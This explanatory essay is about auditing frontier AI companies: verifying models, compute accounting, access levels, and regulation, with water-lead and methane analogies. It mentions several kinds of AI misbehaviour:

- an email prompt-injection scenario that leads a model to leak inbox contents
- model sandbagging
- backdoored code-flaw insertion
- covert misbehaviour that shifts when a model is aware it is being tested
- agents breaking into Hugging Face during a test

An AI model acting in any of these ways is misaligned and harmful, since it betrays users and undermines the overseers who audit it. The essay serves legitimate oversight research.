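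The technical report on the Gemini tests acknowledges gaps in the evidence about what ran inside the enclave. The evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code, because some of it was proprietary, and they couldn't reproduce the exact build of the operating system. An enclave is supposed to protect the auditor even from a dishonest cloud provider, but Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and used its own services to sign and verify the attestation report. Trask and colleagues also don't report checking whether the weights in the enclave were the ones behind the public Gemini service, so the tests don't show whether customers were using the same model.

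*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes an existing Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. Customers can check the enclave against that policy, but they still need to know whether an outside auditor examined the approved version.

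### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust the chip's manufacturer. The company first publishes a commitment to the weights, which, like a hash, fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it provides a proof that someone with those weights ran the agreed calculation on the customer's input and got that answer. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

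The auditor has to trust the mathematics and the program that checks the proofs. She also needs to confirm, while she has access, that the commitment matches the weights she is examining. The proof does not show whether the answer is safe, and it covers the system prompt and filters only if the agreed calculation includes them.

The main obstacle to proving which model produced an output is the amount of computation required. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition model. A language model makes a prediction for every token, so at that rate a 500-token answer would take about two weeks to prove, and a large language model needs far more computation per prediction. Researchers have since built proof systems for language models, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described the overhead as substantial for large models.

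An auditor could reduce the work by asking for proofs of only a random sample of answers. If the company used the wrong model for 1% of them, 300 proofs would have a 95% chance of exposing the substitution. The company would have to record all its answers before it learned which ones she had picked.

### Looking for models nobody disclosed

None of these methods can find a model that the company never mentioned. But training a large model takes a lot of computation, so an auditor can compare the computation the company's chips could have done with what the company says they did, much as a nuclear inspector accounts for plutonium.

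Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each performing $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, and runs them for 90 days. That comes to about $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations. If the work it declares adds up to $2.4 \times 10^{25}$, then $7 \times 10^{24}$ are unaccounted for. A common rule of thumb for the computation needed to train a model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. For 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives $6.3 \times 10^{24}$, so the gap is large enough to hide such a model. But the chips might also have been idle, broken or running failed experiments.

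The records are much less useful for finding altered versions of a known model. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens would take $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or about one second of the cluster's time. No realistic records would be accurate enough to reveal that.

The records also come from the company, so the auditor has to test them. If the company saved intermediate versions of a declared model, she could rerun the training between two randomly chosen consecutive versions and check that the result approximately matches the later one. This would make it harder for the company to hide the computation used for a secret model by overstating the amount used for a declared one. She could also compare the total computation in the records with electricity use and invoices from cloud providers.

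An auditor can show that two models are the same by examining only those two, but it is harder to show that the company runs no others. For that, she needs a full list of the company's chips, including any it rents through a subsidiary or in another country, and a reliable account of what each one did. If the list leaves out a data centre, the remaining records can still be fully consistent with each other. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the information companies give auditors include how they allocate computing power, but this is still a proposal.

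## When is downstream measurement the better choice?

Downstream measurement can be the better choice when a hazard arises only after the point that looks like the source, when it comes from more sources than anyone could inspect, when the auditee controls the instrument at the source, or when parts that are safe separately become dangerous together. In these cases, an auditor can measure in the wrong place even after confirming that she examined the right model.

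### Lead gets in after the treatment plant

Most of the lead in tap water comes from the building's plumbing and the service line, the pipe that connects the building to the water main. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations for Lead and Copper* (2024), the latest federal rule, cites a study which found that where the service line was made of lead, it supplied about 50% to 75% of the lead at the tap. Indoor pipes supplied 20% to 35%, and the tap itself 1% to 3%. Even a perfectly accurate instrument at the treatment plant would miss nearly all of this lead, because it enters the water downstream of the plant.

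In April 2014, Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from the Flint River and stopped adding the chemicals that protect pipes from corrosion. A federal rule required cities to act if more than 10% of their samples contained over 15 micrograms of lead per litre (µg/L), so compliance depended on the 90th percentile. Flint reported a 90th percentile of 6 µg/L for 2014 and 11 µg/L for 2015. For *Evaluating Water Lead Levels During the Flint Water Crisis*, Pieper, Martin and colleagues (2018) worked with residents to test 268 homes in August 2015 and found a 90th percentile of 26.8 µg/L.

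Both sets of samples came from taps, but the city had sampled the wrong homes. At least half should have had lead service lines, but only 9 did in 2014 and 7 of 69 in 2015. To measure the effect, Pieper and colleagues drew groups of 30 homes from their own data. The 90th percentile lead level averaged 18.2 µg/L when no home in the group had a lead service line, 31.2 when half did and 68.4 when all did.

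This can't be the whole explanation, though. Residents volunteered for the independent survey without knowing what their pipes were made of. Only about 12% of those homes had lead service lines, about the same share as in the city's 2015 sample. Differences in how people drew the water may have contributed, and a 90th percentile from 69 homes varies a good deal by chance.

The amount of lead in a sample depends heavily on how long the tap runs first. In the independent survey, the 90th percentile for lead fell from 26.8 µg/L in the first litre to 11.3 after about a minute of running the tap and 6.6 after about three. But in 13% of homes the one-minute sample contained more lead than the first litre, because flakes of rust containing lead were still breaking off. One of the one-minute samples contained 1,051 µg/L.

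The new rule tries to deal with these problems:

- Water systems must take all their samples from homes with lead service lines or lead plumbing, if they have enough of them.
- At homes with lead service lines, residents fill bottles with the first and fifth litres, and the higher reading counts. In a pipe 19 millimetres wide, 4 litres fill about 14 metres, so the fifth litre is more likely to have been standing in the service line.
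- According to EPA (2024), the instructions can't advise residents to flush the pipes before the water stands, or to clean or remove the tap's aerator, a small screen that can trap particles.
- The level at which a system must act falls from 15 to 10 µg/L.

Water systems have until 1 November 2027 to comply. The American Water Works Association, which represents utilities, is challenging the rule, and a federal court heard the case on 30 September 2026, according to NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026). NRDC is one of the groups defending the rule.

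The rule also requires water systems to replace the lead service lines they control, generally within ten years, regardless of tap readings. EPA had concluded from 30 years' experience that replacing pipes only after bad readings did not protect people well enough. Readings from a single home are erratic, so a low one is weak evidence that a lead pipe is safe to leave in the ground. Between August 2015 and March 2016, as Flint's water improved, the median first-litre reading in 156 homes fell from 4.4 to 1.9 µg/L, but the reading rose by at least 5 µg/L in 24 of them.

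### When there are too many sources to visit

Nobody could test every tap in Flint every month, but the city already had monthly measurements of its sewage sludge, which contains lead from plumbing all over town. In *Lead release to potable water during the Flint, Michigan water crisis*, Roy, Tang and Edwards (2019) matched these measurements with five citywide tap surveys and fitted a line:

$$\text{lead in sludge (kg a month)} = 0.483 \times P_{90} + 1.79$$

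$P_{90}$ is the 90th percentile at the tap, in µg/L. A month with 10 kilograms of lead in the sludge would correspond to a 90th percentile of about 17 µg/L. The line accounts for 86% of the variation in the sludge readings.

Two of the researchers describe the results in Undark's *From Sewage Sludge, a New Perspective on the Flint Water Crisis* (2020). More than three-quarters of the extra lead exposure came in June, July and August 2014, a year before the independent tap survey. They also found a peak in mid-2011, about 50% higher than the one in 2014. It coincided with a rise in lead in children's blood that had been attributed to random variation. Later tap tests could not have detected the 2011 peak.

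However, all five tap surveys took place between August 2015 and August 2017, so the estimates for 2011 and 2014 depend on the same line having held in years when nobody had checked it. Sludge also gives only a total for the city, so a parent would still need a test at the kitchen tap to find out how much lead is in the water at home. *The Effects of the Flint Water Crisis on the Educational Outcomes of School-Age Children* (2024) cites an estimate that, at the height of the crisis, children in homes with lead service lines took in 4.5 times as much lead a day as those in homes with copper ones.

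Methane from oil and gas production presents a similar problem on a national scale. The United States has hundreds of thousands of wells, along with tanks, compressors and pipelines, and any of them can leak. Government inventories have traditionally estimated emissions by counting each type of equipment and multiplying the count by an emission factor, which is the average emissions for that type.

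The average can be badly wrong if a few sites emit most of the gas. Suppose that 990 sites leak 1 kilogram an hour and 10 sites leak 200. The total is 2,990 kilograms an hour. An inspector who measures 30 random sites has a 74% chance of missing all ten big leaks. If she does, she would set the factor at 1 and estimate the total at 1,000, about a third of the true figure, even if her measurements were perfect.

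An aircraft can measure a whole region by flying upwind and downwind of it. The emission rate is roughly

$$E = (c_{\text{down}} - c_{\text{up}}) \times u \times w \times h$$

where $c$ is the concentration of methane, $u$ is the wind speed, and $w$ and $h$ are the width and depth of the air that the gas has mixed into. If the concentration rises by 20 micrograms per cubic metre across a plume 50 kilometres wide and 1 kilometre deep, in a wind of 5 metres a second, the region emits 5 kilograms a second, or 18 tonnes an hour. An error of 10% in the wind speed produces an error of 10% in the answer. Cattle and landfills also emit methane, so researchers have to subtract their share. One method is to measure ethane, which natural gas usually contains and cattle don't produce.

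In *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain*, Alvarez and colleagues (2018) combined measurements of whole facilities and checked the result against aircraft data from areas that produced about 30% of US gas. They estimated that the industry emitted 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, or 2.3% of the gas produced, which was about 60% more than EPA's inventory. They thought the inventory probably missed emissions from abnormal conditions, such as equipment faults.

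*US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin et al., 2024) used a different kind of flight to look for plumes at individual sites. It estimated that losses across six regions averaged 2.95% of gas production, roughly three times the rate in the government's inventory. Regional losses ranged from 0.75% to 9.63%, so a national factor would have been wrong nearly everywhere. In 11 of the 15 surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites produced at least half of all well-site emissions.

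Aerial surveys miss small leaks, which Sherwin and colleagues had to estimate by simulation. A 2025 national estimate by James Williams and colleagues attributed about 70% of US oil and gas methane to facilities that each emit less than 100 kilograms an hour, which many satellites would not detect individually. An aerial survey is the better choice for estimating total emissions or finding the worst sites, but someone still has to visit the site to find the cause, such as an open valve.

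### When the auditee controls the instrument

Counting leaks from the air also prevents the operator from editing the readings. This matters most when the operator owns the monitor at the source and would suffer from a bad result.

In July 2014, China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide from existing coal-fired power plants. The strictest limit, 50 milligrams per cubic metre of gas, applied in "key regions" around major cities. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO₂ emissions standards in China*, compared readings from the plants' own stack monitors with satellite measurements. Across 256 plants, the reported concentrations fell by about 14% on average after the limits tightened. In places with looser limits, the satellite data broadly supported the reports. In the key regions, plants reported large reductions, but the satellite data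 didn't show a matching fall.

The satellite was a much cruder instrument than the stack monitors because it measured sulphur dioxide from every source in the area, including steelworks and homes. Those other sources could explain part of the mismatch, so it doesn't prove that any particular plant falsified its data. But the mismatch appeared where plants had the strongest incentive to misreport, which would be a good reason to inspect those plants first.

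Another remedy is to leave the monitor where it is but stop the auditee from handling the readings. China did this with its city air monitors, which local governments had run even though officials' careers depended partly on the results. From about 2012, automated stations sent their readings directly to the national government. Greenstone and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, made 654 separate comparisons of reported coarse-particle levels just before and just after automation. Reported pollution rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher.

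If the air didn't change on those days, the earlier reports had been about 26% too low, because $1/1.35 = 0.74$. Some of the rise could come from differences between the old and new equipment, but automation seems to have exposed a large error without moving the measurement closer to any chimney. An auditor who can secure the source instrument in this way may not need to measure downstream. If she can't, a rough downstream reading that she controls may be more useful than a precise source reading outside her control.

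### A safe model in an unsafe product

With an AI product, the hazard may not exist until someone connects the model to other data and tools. Suppose an auditor tests a model in a chat window and finds that it refuses to reveal private data. A company then gives the model access to a customer's inbox and the web. An attacker sends the customer an email with hidden instructions to copy the other messages to a website. The auditor's test didn't include an inbox, so it couldn't have shown whether the model would follow the hidden instructions.

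Long tasks can also turn a small fault into a common one. If a model takes an unsafe action in 1 of every 1,000 steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such action in a 200-step task is

$$1 - 0.999^{200} = 18\%$$

Filters can make a product safer than its model, but an auditor can't calculate by how much from separate tests and has to test the assembled product. Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests and a filter blocks 95% of harmful answers. If the two fail independently, only 0.5% of harmful requests will succeed. But if the model complies only when the request and answer are in code, and the filter can't read code, the full 10% will succeed.

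*Frontier AI Auditing* divides abstraction errors, in which an auditor takes one part for the whole, into four types.

*Portfolio blindness* occurs when the auditor examines the company's best-known or best-behaved system and overlooks the rest. An AI company typically has many versions of its models, including research models, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A favourable finding about the main product can be correct and still provide no evidence about these other systems.

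*Configuration drift* occurs when the system changes after the audit, or when the audited configuration never matched the one in use. The company might keep the same weights but enable a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model, and the audit's conclusion can then be out of date within days.

The inbox example is a case of *non-compositional safety*, in which safe components form an unsafe system. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk from a worrying model low.

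In a *boundary mismatch*, a company may protect its public service well but leave the stored weights or training system exposed. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the service's filters, so a test of the public service could badly underestimate the danger.

The clearest reason to test downstream is non-compositional safety. Configuration drift is another reason, provided the auditor repeats the tests after important changes. Product tests don't solve the other two problems, because customers never see the internal tools that a portfolio-blind auditor overlooks, and a product test would not detect an exposed copy of the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that the company as a whole is the best unit for an audit, though it acknowledges that this is hard to achieve.

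Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a model to a system, and then to several AI agents working together, adds many more sources of variation in the results. The number of cases to test also grows. A product with five tools that can each be on or off, three filter settings and four system prompts has $2^5 \times 3 \times 4 = 384$ configurations. Running 300 tests on each would mean 115,200 in total. In practice, an auditor would start with the configurations that customers use most and those with the most dangerous tools.

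### One model, many products

The best argument for testing the model is that many products may share it. If a model has learned to insert a security flaw into code under certain conditions, every coding product built on it may inherit the fault. A hundred companies could each test their own product and find nothing, because the fault is too rare to appear in any one set of tests. A thorough audit of the model, with access to its training data and activations, might find the fault, and the developer could then fix it for every product at once.

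Auditing a shared model once could be much cheaper than auditing every product that uses it. If 100 products use the same model, auditing the model for $2 million would cost far less than auditing each product for $200,000, which would total $20 million.

But the model audit covers a product only if the product runs the weights the auditor examined, and even then it can't cover what the builder has added. A sensible division of work is to audit the shared model for dangerous abilities and hidden behaviours, then test each product for faults in its tools, filters and instructions. The product tests can concentrate on those additions, provided the builder can see what the model audit covered.

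Flint also had a shared component, the treatment plant, where one change affected pipes all over the city. An inspector there could have discovered that the city had stopped corrosion control, but only measurements at taps could show how much lead ended up in people's water.

### How much is a better test worth?

Whether to pay for a better test depends on how many more unsafe systems it would catch. Take the earlier invented figures: 20% of systems are unsafe, reports miss 80% of those and direct tests miss 10%. Both methods wrongly fail the same share of safe systems. For each system audited, direct testing prevents an average of

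$$0.2 \times (0.8 - 0.1) = 0.14$$

unsafe approvals. If approving an unsafe system causes a loss $L$, direct testing pays when its added cost is below $0.14L$. With a loss of $10 million, the auditor should be willing to pay up to $1.4 million more per system for direct testing. More generally, it pays when the added cost $c$ satisfies

$$c < q\,(m_1 - m_2)\,L$$

where $q$ is the share of systems that are unsafe, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the shares of unsafe systems that the cheaper and dearer methods miss.

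The rule sometimes favours downstream measurement. Suppose a model audit misses 60% of unsafe products, because most of their faults come from tools and filters, while a product test misses 20%. If 20% of products are unsafe, as before, the product test is worth up to $0.08L$ more per product, or $800,000 if the loss $L$ is $10 million.

The answer is sensitive to the inputs:

- If half of the unsafe systems can prepare for the direct test, as in the earlier example of plants that clean up for a visit, the limit on the added cost falls from $0.14L$ to $0.055L$.
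- If only 1% of systems are unsafe, the limit falls to $0.007L$. That is $70,000 for a loss of $10 million, but $70 million for a loss of $10 billion.
- If the dearer test also fails more safe systems, the auditor has to subtract the cost of those mistakes. Suppose that it fails 10% of safe systems instead of 5%, and that wrongly blocking one costs $2 million. The subtraction is $0.8 \times 0.05 \times \$2$ million, or $80,000 per system.

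The rule leaves out deterrence. In Gujarat, plants polluted less after the auditors began reporting more honestly, so a good test can prevent losses even at plants that would have passed anyway. The rule also treats the loss $L$ as known, but for a rare disaster, the auditor may not know it within a factor of a hundred. The rule then mainly helps her see which assumption determines her decision.

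### Using both and investigating disagreement

An auditor doesn't have to choose one method. Here is what happens if she uses both on 1,000 systems with the same miss rates, assuming that each method wrongly fails 5% of safe systems and that their errors are independent:

| Result | Unsafe systems | Safe systems |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 16 | 722 |
| Report passes, direct test fails | 144 | 38 |
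| Report fails, direct test passes | 4 | 38 |
| Both fail | 36 | 2 |

If she uses the direct test alone, she will approve 20 unsafe systems and reject 40 safe ones. If she uses both and correctly resolves every disagreement, she will approve 16 unsafe systems and reject 2 safe ones. The main benefit is that she rejects fewer safe systems by mistake.

This requires 224 investigations, which may be too many. If she cares mostly about missed hazards, she can start with the 42 systems that passed the direct test but had an unfavourable report. These include 4 of the 20 unsafe systems that the direct test missed. Rejecting every system that fails either method would also leave 16 unsafe approvals, but it would reject 78 safe systems.

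Systems that pass both methods are only slightly less likely to be unsafe than those that pass the direct test alone (2.2% compared with 2.6%).

Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model test and a product test each miss 40% of unsafe systems. Together they will miss 16% if their errors are independent, but 40% if they both miss the same systems. That could happen if the company supplied the same unrepresentative model version for both tests.

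A disagreement can also show the auditor where to look next. If the model passes and the product fails, she should examine the tools, the system prompt and the filters. If the model fails and the product passes, the filters are probably preventing the harm. She then needs to find out how easily someone could get around them, and how well the company protects the weights from theft.

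## How much access do auditors of AI companies need, and what does it cost?

An auditor can trace a fault to the tools, the filters or the weights only if the company lets her examine them. How much access she needs depends partly on the claim she is checking and how much she can trust what the company tells her.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Each ties a degree of confidence in an audit's conclusion to the access and methods behind it, and each adds to the access of the level below:

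| Level | Duration | Access to models | Records and staff | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with output probabilities and written reasoning; safety filters on or off | The company's written statements, an organisation chart, interviews with key staff | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to several systems, with all safeguards removable | Decision records, past incidents, samples of training logs and data, records of computing use, wider interviews | $1 million or more |
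| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models | Training data, any process or decision, all relevant staff | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | As level 3, plus tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware | Full access for several independent teams, with inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor runs her own tests on one system and trusts most of what the company says about itself. She can detect dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures in the safeguards, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. She can't detect an ability that takes unusual skill to bring out, a written safety procedure that the company doesn't follow, or a model that the company didn't mention. The paper acknowledges that some other fields wouldn't call this an audit.

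At level 2, the auditor uses the company's documents to decide where to look but bases her conclusions mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She reruns a sample of the company's tests, examines the model's internals for signs of sandbagging, and checks statistically that the model she examined is the one customers use. She also reads release checklists and asks staff whether decisions actually followed them. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. She still has to assume that the parts she sampled resemble the rest and that the company isn't trying to deceive her.

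At level 3, the auditor may examine anything. Software monitors for changes in the models' behaviour and for undeclared computing work, and she reviews major decisions as the company makes them. She should catch most concealment. She now mostly has to trust her own side, namely that the monitoring works and that at least one of the several auditors is honest and competent. Someone other than the company has to pay the auditors.

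Level 4 is designed to detect cheating even by a determined, well-funded company. Several teams with no shared dependencies check the same facts, inspectors arrive unannounced, technicians destroy samples of the hardware to look for tampering, and employees can earn a bounty for reporting undeclared computing. In the paper, the intended uses include verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

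The important step is from level 2 to level 3, because audits at the first two levels may well find mistakes but are less likely to find fraud. A favourable level 2 report will therefore do little to reassure a reader who suspects the company of lying.

In January 2026 the paper described level 1 as achievable, since early pilots had already taken place, and predicted that level 2 would become feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. It gave early 2027 as a possible date for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4, both only with large investments. It recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI (systems no more than about a year behind the best) and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

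These levels are based on judgement and on practice in other industries. I would treat them with some caution because, in AuditBench's experiments with planted faults, tools for reading activations often helped less than simple tricks with text. I expect much of the extra confidence at higher levels to come from records, interviews and repeated checks.

 Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that test AI models and would gain from the demand.

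### What the extra money has to buy

The paper describes its cost figures as loose and very uncertain, but they show that shallow audits aren't always cheaper. A company that released eight models a year and bought a level 1 audit for each would spend between $2.4 million and $4.8 million, in the same range as a year of continuous access at level 3.

The earlier rule for comparing tests applies here too. Suppose a level 1 audit costs $450,000 and a level 2 audit costs $1 million. If 5% of systems have a serious hidden fault, and the deeper audit misses 50% of those faults instead of 70%, it pays for itself when the loss from approving a faulty system exceeds

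$$\frac{\$550{,}000}{0.05 \times (0.7 - 0.5)} = \$55 \text{ million}$$

The miss rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. If the deeper audit missed 65% of the faults, the threshold would rise to $220 million.

### Access under the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show how they meet the AI Act's requirements. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) notes that signatories commit to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including, where appropriate, access to internal parts of the model and to versions without safeguards. The Code therefore covers access to the model as well as documents, but it doesn't define how much access is sufficient.

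*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* tries to fill that gap. Under the Code, appropriate access may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", and the paper matches an access level to each:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the Code | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates, or new models that pose little systemic risk |
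| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | Models with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

This matching is the paper's own interpretation, and under it the Code requires fairly little. If black-box access and minimal information count as best practice, a signatory could keep its promise on some releases without letting outsiders see any of the model's activations.

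The AL numbers are also easy to confuse with the assurance levels. AL3 describes one evaluation of one model, so an evaluator could have it and still learn nothing about how the company decides what to release. Assurance level 1, the lowest, includes output probabilities, which *Expanding External Access* counts as grey-box.

The paper treats time as a separate part of access, and in practice it may be the scarcest part. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three people working a 40-hour week have 120 person-hours. The blue team in the sandbagging game had 240 person-hours for five models and still ran out of time.

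### Who has to justify a request?

Developers and evaluators disagree about where to start. The developers' view appears in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of leading AI companies. It recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary and protecting weights and training data. What is necessary depends on the job:

- To rerun a company's tests, an assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules.
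- To review the company's safety reasoning, she needs documents, including the thresholds behind its decisions.
- To apply her own methods, she may need only a representative model and existing documents, though a version with less safety training could help.

Matching auditors' access to the job is sensible. The report notes that reruns often reveal subtle but important errors, and that documents show how a company designed a system rather than how the system operates. But somebody has to decide the minimum access auditors need, and if the company decides, it can leave out what would have shown the problem.

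Apollo Research wants evaluators to have at least the model's unedited reasoning, its activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune the model. One piece of evidence is an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks.

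For this experiment, the researchers had to rewrite a model's reasoning partway through, which a black-box auditor can't do, but they didn't need to read activations or copy weights. The result supports giving auditors the deeper access needed to edit a model's reasoning, which a company could offer through a controlled interface.

Apollo Research also argues that evaluators should assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this always affects the results. The earlier evidence is more mixed, since many models hardly changed their behaviour. Apollo's argument for using activations is stronger if they are treated as another source of leads, because the auditors in the sandbagging game got both useful signals and false alarms from their probes.

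Its most practical proposal is parity, which means giving outside evaluators access equivalent to what the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it. The company would then have to justify each refusal, whereas the Forum's approach requires the auditor to justify each request. Parity should also reduce the cost, because the company has already built the tools. It doesn't help, though, with anything the company's own testers never examined.

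### What the law secures

A regulator, the European Commission, has the clearest legal right to examine a model. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the information it has is insufficient. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under the Act's original timetable, from 2 August 2026 the Commission could fine companies that refuse access up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

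Article 92 secures access to the model, although it doesn't mention weights by name. An outside auditor benefits only if the Commission appoints her. The Code covers more auditors, but it gives them no right of their own to demand more access than the company offers. Apollo Research suggests that the EU issue guidelines on what "state of the art" access means, which auditors could at least cite when asking for more.

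The state laws in California and New York mainly require developers to provide documents. As enacted in 2025, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). An auditor can compare these documents with what the company does, but they don't give her access to the model.

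Government investigators can sometimes compel companies to disclose more than auditors can. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into several AI companies in 2026, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the agency will demand documents and testimony from executives. That evidence would help the agency, but not an auditor preparing a report for customers.

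### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that it is one page long. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of checks:

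1. Controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

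At the third layer, the auditor checks only whether a safeguard works as the company intended. A filter designed to stop only the crudest requests could pass this test, even if it should stop more.

The quoted text provides for an assessment, but it also doesn't guarantee the auditor access to the model or to any particular documents. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, and Baker Botts notes that there is no formal enforcement. A separate presidential order in June could give the government more direct access to models. Crowell & Moring describe it as setting up a scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, but that scheme is also voluntary.

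CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each board committee should also aim to meet by 31 January. The auditor may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Each company also chooses its own auditor, as plants did under the old system in Gujarat.

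### Security objections and replies

Companies have good reasons to worry about deep access. Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google and advice from 39 experts. They rated how much each kind of access could help an attacker. These are some of the ratings:

| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
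|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Reading weights and activations | High | – | Medium | High |
| Changing weights and activations | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High |

Even queries carry some risk, because a rival can train a copy of the model on its answers. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after an audit are a danger at every level of access. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and few of their real cases involved evaluators. The closest case was in February 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the whole model, weights included, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

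The table also puts reading weights and reading activations in one row, which makes activations look riskier than they need to be. An auditor can receive activations through a controlled interface without getting the model itself, which anyone with a copy of the weights has. This access still carries some risk. *Expanding External Access* cites research in which output probabilities alone revealed details of a model's architecture.

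Other objections are harder to solve with technology. An auditor who works for several companies may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Privacy law can restrict access to training data, and export controls can prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. Deep audits also require help from the company's own engineers, who may lack the time or experience to set up secure access.

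*Frontier AI Auditing* replies that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers. It suggests several arrangements that could work for AI:

- Auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored devices that the company issues.
- They use an isolated environment that returns test results without releasing the weights.
- Different auditors see different parts, so that no one person could reconstruct the whole.
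- People who see a company's secrets stay out of decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

Hurel and colleagues add accounts that expire automatically, security checks on the auditors themselves, and agreements on how to report a leak. *Expanding External Access* suggests a dedicated liaison to save engineers' time. The security measures address much of the worry about theft, but export rules still apply when auditors work in a secure room, so the company may have to find an auditor who is legally allowed to see the material.

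Some security measures also weaken the audit. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing their queries, which could reveal theft. But the logs would also show the company the auditor's test questions, and *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for secure environments that keep those questions from developers so that they can't train models to pass. Hurel and colleagues also suggest contracts that require evaluators to destroy data. If that includes the auditor's raw results, she can't defend her findings when the company disputes them. As a compromise, a third party could hold both the logs and the results.

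Staged access, in which the auditor starts with queries and goes deeper only when necessary, would reduce both the risk and the cost, but how well it works depends on what triggers the next stage. If the auditors in the sandbagging game had needed suspicious outputs before they could fine-tune a model, they would never have fine-tuned Cedar. It is safer to base deeper access on how much harm the model could do.

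A shortage of auditors may limit these audits for some time. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can assess rigorously and securely, and strict security checks could exclude some of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes accreditation and teams from several organisations, but at level 3 each company would need several accredited auditors for years.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the auditor count the refusal against it and that there be a fair process for settling disputes. Financial auditors do something similar when they qualify an opinion, or decline to give one, because they couldn't get enough evidence. This puts pressure on an AI company only if its customers, insurers or regulators insist on a clean report.

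## What have auditors working inside AI companies found?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let outside auditors work inside their companies and examine records that outsiders don't normally see. Most of the published findings come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR had worked with both companies before, but in an earlier statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it called its pre-release tests informal and said it did not yet have formal commitments on access.

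### What the agents wrote to each other

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July that a swarm of its agents was probably responsible.

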